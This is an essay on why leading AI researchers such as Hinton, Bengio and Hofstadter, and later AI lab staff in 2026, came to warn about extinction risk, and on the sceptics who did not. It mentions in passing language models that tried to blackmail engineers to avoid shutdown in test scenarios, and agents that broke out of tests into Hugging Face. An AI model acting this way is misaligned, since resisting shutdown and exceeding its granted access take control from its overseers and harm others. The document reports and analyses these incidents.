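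Only one recent result hints at a change among researchers more generally. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. Some of the difference could be a real change, but the earlier question was about AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an option. A researcher who is happy with the pace of most AI work might still want to halt development of the most powerful systems.

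Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The AI Impacts results suggest that this had already happened by 2023, when a third of researchers wanted slower progress but only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

On the available evidence, researchers as a group became more supportive of safety work between 2016 and 2022, and headline risk estimates have risen since then mostly because surveys asked different people. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but no published survey has asked a comparable sample the same questions. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they were not on its blog in January 2026. In November, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the extinction question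 for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and still compared their answers with human answers from 2023.

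## Why did some leading researchers change their minds, and others not?

In 2023, three famous scientists said they had badly misjudged how soon machines could match people, while the typical AI researcher's estimate of existential risk stayed about the same. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had helped develop the techniques behind modern AI, and Douglas Hofstadter had been writing about minds and machines since the 1970s. All three had expected human-level AI to take many decades or even centuries, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded them that it could be close.

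Other prominent researchers saw the same systems and kept their views. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio in 2018, thinks language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think even very capable AI will change society slowly. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing.

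### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton spent his career on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. For decades they had little practical use. According to a *New Yorker* profile, he thought the project might succeed a century later, after his death. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising.

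Geoffrey Hinton used to give little thought to the dangers of AI. According to the London Review of Books, he once said that he would have done the work whatever it led to, because the joy of discovery was too sweet. In a December 2024 interview, published by the Nobel Prize as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he used to assume that superintelligence was far in the future and that he could worry about the danger later, and that he wished he had worried sooner.

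Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind in February 2023, according to Time (2023). Until then he had believed that the brain was better than any machine and that machines would improve by becoming more like it. He then began to suspect that digital systems already had the better design and were just smaller. He left Google that May, partly because of his age, and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

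Using ChatGPT added to Hinton's unease. He had thought up a rude reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that he was calling the channel fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing Fox to the addictive drug OxyContin, which astonished him. The exchange is only modest evidence of understanding, since he gave ChatGPT a hint, but few people in AI had expected a program to do even this so soon.

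### Hinton's argument about copies

Hinton's main argument is about how brains and computers pass on what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Two digital computers with the same weights behave identically, so a company can run thousands of copies of a model and show each one different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights (*w*) to absorb what it saw. The copies then average their proposed changes (Δ), and all of them make the same update. With *K* copies:

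new *w* = old *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₖ*) / *K*

Every copy has now learned from data that only the other copies saw. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired the same way. Instead, a teacher has to say or do things until the student learns to produce similar results. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls computation that depends on one particular piece of hardware "mortal", because the knowledge dies with the hardware unless a younger machine or person has slowly learned to imitate it.

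Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. Bengio cites a figure of about 39 bits per second for speech, so a person would have to talk nonstop for about 800 years to transmit as much. Much of what the copies exchange is probably redundant, so this doesn't mean they learn 800 years' worth of lessons. Hinton himself compared the copies, in Fortune (2023), to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

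That comparison describes training better than everyday use. A chatbot's weights don't normally change when it works something out with one user, so the other copies learn nothing from it until the company trains the model again. But the argument explains how a single model can contain far more knowledge than any person has, despite having fewer connections than a brain.

Hinton's argument that a system that knows more than people could be dangerous relies on subgoals, which a system pursues because they help with its main task. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton predicts that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining more control helps with almost everything. He also thinks that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The one good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother, which took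 a lot of evolution to produce. Elected officials control experts who know more than they do, but the gap in intelligence is small and both sides are human.

Hinton does not think disaster is certain. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer that people who say AI will inevitably take over are as "crazy" as those who say all will be fine. He guessed at the time that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within four to 19 years. A year later, he hoped that developers could give AI something like a mother's concern for her child (Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, 2025). In June 2026, he still expected machines to become much smarter than people soon (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, 2026).

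### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio had already read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI and found its arguments for worrying intellectually sound, but they did not change what he worked on. He explained why in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* in August 2023. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so he saw little point in designing safety measures for it. The systems in his own laboratory were also too incompetent to feel threatening.

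When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because it had largely mastered language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had expected to require new ideas, including some from his own research. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had mostly used more computing power and more or better data. If reasoning could improve that much without a new design, the remaining gap to human-level AI was probably smaller than he had assumed. He now gave 90% odds that it would arrive in five to 20 years.

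Bengio took all winter and much of the spring to change his mind, according to Time. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

Bengio now argues that companies are racing to build systems smarter than people while nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend. He also sees a political problem, because even a controllable superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a safer kind of advanced AI. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. In the same interview he called for treaties and compared the challenge to nuclear weapons.

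### Bengio's answers to common objections

In July 2024, after a year of debates, many of them with LeCun, Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. One objection is that language models only predict the next word and have no "true" intelligence. He replies that the risk depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it works. Hinton goes further and argues that a system can only become very good at predicting the next word by understanding what came before.

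Others say that human-level AI is too far away to regulate. Bengio answers that laws and treaties take years or decades, and that before ChatGPT most researchers, himself included, thought its abilities were decades away. That record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including his own, because researchers who once expected progress too late could next expect it too soon.

Some people accept that AI will match humans but doubt that it will go much further. Bengio thinks matching the best AI researchers would be enough for it to do so. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of one system day and night to build better AI, which would in turn be better at AI research. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could lead from human-level AI to superintelligence in months, although that depends on how much of the work is waiting for experiments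 to run on scarce computers.

He argues that companies can't be relied on to build safe systems, because they can't fully write down what "safe" means. Suppose a company gives a system a goal *G* and a written set of safety rules *S*. The rules work when *G* is easy to achieve within any reasonable reading of *S*, but when it is hard, the system searches for a reading that permits *G*, as lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. A more capable system would find more loopholes. People fix loopholes in laws after companies exploit them, but they may not get many chances to fix the rules for a superintelligence.

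Accelerationists, who want faster AI development, argue that delay would postpone medical breakthroughs. Bengio accepts that it would, but says it would be better to cure cancer a little later than to risk everyone's life. People would die during the delay, so it is justified only if the risk is large enough and the extra time reduces that risk. On competition between the United States and China, he argues that both countries have an interest in a treaty because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them both. He concedes that compliance would be hard to verify because software is easy to hide, and suggests monitoring the advanced chips that training requires.

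Critics also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite loss outweighs everything else. Bengio replies that the chance is not tiny, citing the median estimate of 5% from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. That answers the comparison, though the survey is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Many of these exchanges stem from a disagreement about who has to prove what. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is no need to worry, while many sceptics want strong evidence before governments restrict a useful technology. Bengio illustrates the difference with two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction had about a 10% chance of working and that the cautious course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and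 take precautions. Both approaches make sense, Fermi's for a scientist deciding what to claim and Szilard's for a government deciding what to prepare for.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from physical parts. He learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he came to see AI as the art of making rigid machines behave fluidly. In Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, recorded in 2023, he said he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind.

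His confidence faded over a long period. He lists a computer's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, then victories at Go, better translation, and finally programs that answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He had told a room of Google engineers years earlier that AI terrified him, but he kept criticising language models in public until shortly before the interview. By 2023 he was thinking about the subject almost every day, and it depressed him.

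The design of language models also surprised him. Signals pass through the network in only one direction, and he would never have thought anything deep could come from that. This slightly understates what the models do, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next, which creates a kind of loop over a long answer.

In the 1960s Hofstadter wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he decided that its words meant nothing because they did not correspond to anything in the world. He thinks that when a system's words track real things consistently and for long enough, people have to accept that the words have meaning. He then infers that the system has ideas, that having ideas involves thinking, and that thinking involves some degree of consciousness. Each step is open to dispute, and Hofstadter himself calls this reasoning a slippery slope.

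His fear also differs from Hinton's. He thinks AI might destroy humanity, but he is at least as troubled that it might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. That could happen without any loss of life, and a technical solution to alignment would not prevent it. He still does not trust the systems, and in The Decoder (2023) he calls it "a deep mistake" to treat programs with no experience beyond text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world.

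### Yann LeCun and the limits of language models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he thinks language models lack abilities they would need to do so, including understanding the physical world, lasting memory and planning. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, and that most of what the child learns about the world is not written down.

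In lectures from 2023, LeCun added a mathematical argument. If each word a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for an answer of 1,000 words and about one in 22,000 for an answer of 10,000 words. By this argument, it should be almost impossible for models to complete long pieces of work correctly.

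The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Programmers make many errors and fix most of them after a test fails. Companies now train models in a similar way, rewarding them for reasoning that reaches a correct answer and for completing tasks with software tools, as Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face could hardly have done so if they had been unable to recover from early mistakes. This part of LeCun's argument now looks weak. His point about physical understanding is less affected, because most of the recent progress has been in language, mathematics and code.

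Other critics of language models have had a similar experience. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2023 to Hinton's remark that neural networks work well, since they still made random mistakes and nobody could trust them. Unreliability is less reassuring than it seems, because an unreliable system can still do damage. Marcus himself had signed the pause letter that spring.

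LeCun's second argument is that people can build safety into the design. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system with a model of the world and a set of built-in costs. The system predicts the results of different series of actions, adds up the costs of each and carries out the series with the lowest total. Designers fix the basic costs, and training can't change them. A kitchen robot, for example, could have a very high cost for moving a knife near a person. LeCun expects engineers to improve such guardrails gradually, as they did with aircraft safety.

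Bengio's point about loopholes applies to this design. The robot avoids only what its designers defined as harm, and only when its world model predicts that harm correctly. LeCun has a better reply to Hinton's fear of AI seeking power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and does not automatically accompany intelligence. But a system can seek control as a step toward another goal without such a drive, so the designers would have to anticipate that too.

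LeCun and Bengio agree on more than their debates suggest. LeCun's 2023 lectures described language models as impossible to control, which is also what worries Bengio. It didn't worry LeCun because he thought the models would never become capable enough for it to matter, and he planned to replace them with something safer. If companies keep making language models more capable and don't adopt his design, his view that they can't be controlled becomes a reason for concern.

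### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the much slower work of changing how people and organisations operate. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

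They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This expectation also supports their answer to fears about misaligned AI, which is that an organisation would not give a system control of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. A system that took instructions absurdly literally, they argue, would fail long before then. For the remaining risk, they recommend ordinary precautions such as audits, monitoring and limits on an AI system's access to other computers.

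This is probably the best case against urgent alarm, because it does not depend on AI staying weak. It also fits what many researchers believe. In the University College London survey, most of their worries were about how people use AI. Its weakness is that some dangers can arise before society adopts the technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them internally. Bengio's scenario of AI systems improving AI could also take place inside one company.

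*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a less helpful reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay's argument is wrong.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with the researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, partly because the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones is growing. They want institutional reform and call society's ability to absorb shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks.

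The remaining disagreement with Bengio is narrower than the labels suggest. Automation could speed up AI research a great deal if the research consists mostly of checkable tasks, such as making a program run faster. If it depends instead on judging which ideas are worth pursuing, the gap that Kapoor and his colleagues describe should slow it down.

### Is talk of extinction a distraction?

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on a paper about the dangers of language models responded to the 2023 pause letter. They argued that AI's harms come from the decisions of people and companies, and listed worker exploitation, data taken without permission and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems. They also thought that talk of powerful future minds made the products sound more impressive and the companies less responsible for harm.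 The journalist Garrison Lovely writes that AI ethics researchers often complain that such talk is hype and a distraction.

Part of their case is Bender's argument that a system trained only on text learns which words go together but never what they refer to, so it isn't the kind of thing that can have intentions to fear. Hofstadter responds directly to this with his account of meaning. Bengio responds that the question hardly matters, because a program that copies itself to another computer has escaped whether or not it understands the word "escape".

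Since the pause letter, critics have continued to argue that warnings about future AI distract from present harms. Futurism reports that a writer named Reisner heard Bengio warn that AI might one day deceive its creators and influence public opinion, and noticed that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already influencing it. Reisner also thought Bengio had neglected chatbots' effects on mental health. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism in a talk called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

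The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is weak as a claim about the public, since Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little sign that headlines about extinction make people care less about those harms. It is stronger as a claim about politicians and funders, whom the experiments did not cover, because a minister who spends time on superintelligence has less time for problems such as discrimination in hiring software.

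Bengio answers that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet because child labour also needs attention, and that recent AI bills tend to cover both present and future harms. He thinks that the two camps should be allies because both want public oversight, and that their quarrel mainly helps companies that want none. His argument is persuasive for rules that serve both camps, such as independent audits, but less so where the camps want different things. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't help an artist whose work a company used without permission.

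The objection about responsibility has somewhat changed how Bengio writes. In his September 2026 essay, he explains that when he says an AI system "seeks" something, he is describing the result of its training, and that his wording does not excuse the companies that chose to train it that way.

### What a famous convert's testimony is worth

A warning from a researcher who has changed their mind seems persuasive because it goes against their interests. Hinton cast doubt on his life's work and gave up a senior job at Google. Bengio has described how painful it is to suspect that one's research could do great harm, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry. He now leads an organisation whose funding depends on governments sharing his concern, but he took on that role two years after he changed his mind.

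Hinton and Bengio's expertise covers only part of the argument about AI risk. They know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, so their surprise at GPT-4 is good evidence that progress was faster than the field expected. But they have no special knowledge of whether governments will respond in time or how quickly companies will hand over important decisions. Their estimate of when human-level AI would arrive changed most, and by their own account they had just been badly wrong about that.

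The three conversions also provide less than three times as much evidence as one, because they were not independent. All three researchers were reacting to the same few systems within months of each other. Bengio drew on Hinton's argument about digital hardware, and Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton expressed regret. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and thinks that a leading scientist is twice as likely to change sides if the danger is real as if it is not. One conversion should raise their estimate to about 10%, and three independent ones to about 30%. These three should raise it to somewhere between the two, probably nearer 10%.

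The news also favours dramatic stories, so the public hears about researchers who change their minds but rarely about those who reconsider the risk and remain unworried. The surveys of researchers partly correct for this bias, and they found no general rise in concern in 2023.

Bengio's account suggests another reason to be cautious about everyone involved. He had known the main arguments for years but set them aside while they threatened his sense of doing good, then took them to heart when he pictured his grandchild. Feelings may have delayed or hastened his change of mind, but either way they don't affect whether the arguments are sound. The same applies to sceptics who have built careers or companies on AI. Field found that less worried experts knew less about safety ideas, which partly fits Bengio's experience, since he began reading seriously about the subject only after he was alarmed.

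### Did the events of 2025 and 2026 change any sceptic's mind?

Hinton and Bengio see recent misbehaviour by AI systems as support for their predictions. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton cites language models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, and says LeCun is too optimistic. The blackmail took place in fictional scenarios that researchers had set up, but the break-in at Hugging Face was real. Bengio suggests that both kinds of behaviour come from training. Models learn from text by people who value survival and control. Further training then rewards them for reaching goals, and staying switched on and gaining influence usually help them do that. He presents these explanations as hypotheses, and expects the behaviour to become more serious as models improve unless companies change how they train them.

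These events do not seem to have converted anyone as prominent as Hinton, although some AI company staff resigned with public warnings in 2026. Among the leading sceptics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan came closest to changing their minds when they restated their view in November and addressed automated AI research. Even then, they developed their view more than they reversed it, because they had always expected AI to be transformative.

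The incidents may have changed few minds because each side could explain them. Bengio saw agents breaking out of a test to reach a goal as the behaviour that safety researchers had long feared. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could blame a company for giving its software too much access, as the journalist Higgins did. LeCun had said all along that nobody could control language models. ChatGPT was different because it did something that Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had thought was decades away.

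Evidence of that kind is now more likely to come from AI research. If automated research made AI systems improve several times faster, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why human institutions had not limited the pace. If most of the research were automated and progress hardly sped up, Bengio would have reason to doubt his scenario of a leap to superintelligence within months.

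## Why did AI company staff begin warning the public in 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within two days, researchers who still worked at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Most seem to have been voicing a fear they already held, since several described it as common among their colleagues. Some had also come to expect the danger sooner, and the events of that summer had probably made it easier to speak.

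### The "right to warn"

People who left OpenAI before 2024 could lose a lot of money by criticising it. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage it. Those who refused or broke the promise could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned, and they weren't allowed to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so in future.

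OpenAI was losing safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had left the group working on the safety of very advanced AI much smaller.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, usually called the "right to warn" letter. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they wanted protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks, and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous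 AI system was not illegal.

Because of these agreements, former staff's silence before 2024 is weak evidence that they were unworried. But the agreements restricted criticism of OpenAI more than talk about AI in general. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, had signed the standard agreement. He still said on a podcast in spring 2023 that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died (Fortune, 2023).

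### The July letter

A much larger group spoke up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that people could not understand or control the results.

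This letter was fairly safe to sign. It accused no company of anything, senior executives signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It also showed each signatory how many colleagues shared their concern.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general knowledge and skills from enormous amounts of data. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes why he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

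According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under. He did not allege a hidden accident or call the work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had interviewed him, told PBS that Coxon moved to Anthropic for its safety reputation and decided within months that no company could do this safely.

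Coxon's post is therefore a judgement about incentives from someone who had seen both companies from the inside. It is useful evidence of how staff think and talk, but weaker evidence about whether either company had broken its own safety rules.

### The replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning 83 minutes after it appeared, going by the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He was talking about future systems, and called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online.

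Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account. Marks, who said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that senior employees tended to be more concerned than junior ones. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

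On 29 September, Reuters reported on video statements that the safety nonprofit Palisade Research had collected from other current and former staff. The report, which The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

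These are the main estimates from that month:

| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% chance of extinction, with no date given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% is a reasonable estimate for extinction |
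| Paul Christiano | Board member, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | 4% risk of catastrophe over the next year, 15% over three years |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | No figure for extinction, but sees several ways AI could go badly |

The estimates cover different events and periods, so they agree less than their closeness to 10% suggests. Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is also easy to misread. "Could" is compatible with a small chance, and Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, after the end of the decade.

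Christiano is a less direct witness to what happens inside the companies than the others. The OpenAI Foundation had just appointed him to its board and its safety committee, and he was to attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He had also been a government adviser on AI.

### Why this warning spread

Other people had resigned with similar warnings, and far fewer people noticed. These are the numbers of views their posts received on the social network X:

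| Resignation | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 150 million in about two days |

The first two figures come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), and the third from Fortune (2026). One person can view a post several times, so the number of views is not the number of people who saw it. The difference is still very large, and Coxon was less senior than Leike.

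Hubinger's support probably explains part of it. Critics can dismiss someone who has just quit as disgruntled, but they can't so easily dismiss the person who runs the relevant research at the same company. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became far more explosive once he backed it, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

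Lichtenberg gives two other explanations. Most Americans had turned against new data centres since February, so the public already disliked something AI companies were doing when the warning came. The post may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

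Some of the coverage was critical. The AI reporter at Fortune complained that posts like his left the public anxious and unsure what to do, and GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger had not explained how AI would kill everyone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. The engineer's prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the dates that insiders give.

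### Old fears or new ones?

Staff may have started warning the public because they had become more worried or because they had become more willing to say so. If hundreds of them had changed their minds after seeing unreleased models, their alarm would be new evidence about what those models can do. The public would learn less about AI, though still something about the staff, if they were disclosing an old belief.

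Most of the evidence suggests that staff were disclosing concerns they already held. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed fear in private. Wang and Turner described a belief that was already widespread. Christiano had given his estimate publicly three years earlier, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

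Nanda's case shows why people with such fears might keep fairly quiet. In an online debate in 2025, he argued that a few more safety researchers speaking out would make little difference when Hinton was already doing so. He also worried that harming a company's image would make its leaders think less of safety staff, who would then have less influence over important decisions. He had never hidden his view that the risks were real, but by the time of his video a year later, he had decided that it was worth speaking directly to the public.

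There is also some evidence that views really changed, mostly about when the danger would come. Christiano had long been known for expecting fairly gradual progress, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2023 he had put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22%. His new figure of 15% covers only three years, so he now expected much of the risk to come sooner, without necessarily thinking the total was higher.

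Recent events had affected others too. Marks cited models that had broken out of test environments and into real companies. Coxon told Axios that AI systems recognising when someone is testing them had gone from science fiction to "a daily fact" of the job. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who now works at a nonprofit, told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast".

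Nobody has published surveys of the same company staff's views on extinction from before and after the summer, so the size of any change is unknown. The people who spoke are also a poor sample of their colleagues, because most of the companies' thousands of employees said nothing in public, and an employee who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain by arguing with such a popular post.

### A model of speaking out

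A small event can cause many people to speak even if nobody's beliefs have changed. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this happens with his threshold model of collective action. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten employees all believe that their company is taking a terrible risk. One will speak even if nobody else has, another will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for the other nine. When the first employee speaks, the second does too, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

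Now change one threshold by one. If the second employee decides to wait for two people, the first speaks and nobody follows. The same small change elsewhere in the group gives very different results:

| Change to the group | Number who speak |
|---|---|
| None (thresholds 0 to 9) | 10 |
| The person with threshold 0 now waits for one other | 0 |
| The person with threshold 1 now waits for two others | 1 |
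| The person with threshold 5 now waits for six others | 5 |

All ten employees are equally worried in every row, but an outsider who counted how many spoke out would conclude that the company was in revolt in one case and calm in another.

The process also works in reverse. If someone outside the group where only one person speaks resigns and speaks too, those two voices are enough to prompt two more employees. The resulting four are enough to prompt the next two, and soon everyone has spoken. Coxon may have had this effect in September.

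Some employees seem to have understood the problem well. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The July letter gave staff similar information about a different subject, letting people who had thought they were nearly alone see more than a thousand names.

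The timing in September fits the model. Several staff spoke within a day of Coxon, many of them by replying to him or quoting him. Had they been reacting only to the break-in at Hugging Face, they would probably have posted sooner, since they had already had seven weeks to do so. But nobody can observe thresholds directly, and almost any wave of protest can be made to fit the model afterwards. The news coverage gave staff another reason to speak that week, because journalists and the public were suddenly listening.

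In the threshold model, people reveal what they already think, whereas in an information cascade, which Lichtenberg also discusses, they set aside their own judgement and copy others because so many seem to agree. If staff were copying each other, twenty warnings would provide little more evidence than one. Such copying is a greater risk among the public than among researchers such as Hubinger and Nanda, who had worked on the problem for years.

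### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful. The suspicion was reasonable in September 2026 because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning its own public offering.

Financial self-interest does not explain Coxon's case well. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had called OpenAI irresponsible and was leaving the industry. He did gain fame, which could earn him money later.

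The charge that the warnings are marketing is harder to rule out for people who stayed. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that the fear was not marketing. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale had made them rich. Thomas may well have meant it, but he could make the offer without giving up any equity, because nobody can buy a 1% better chance of survival.

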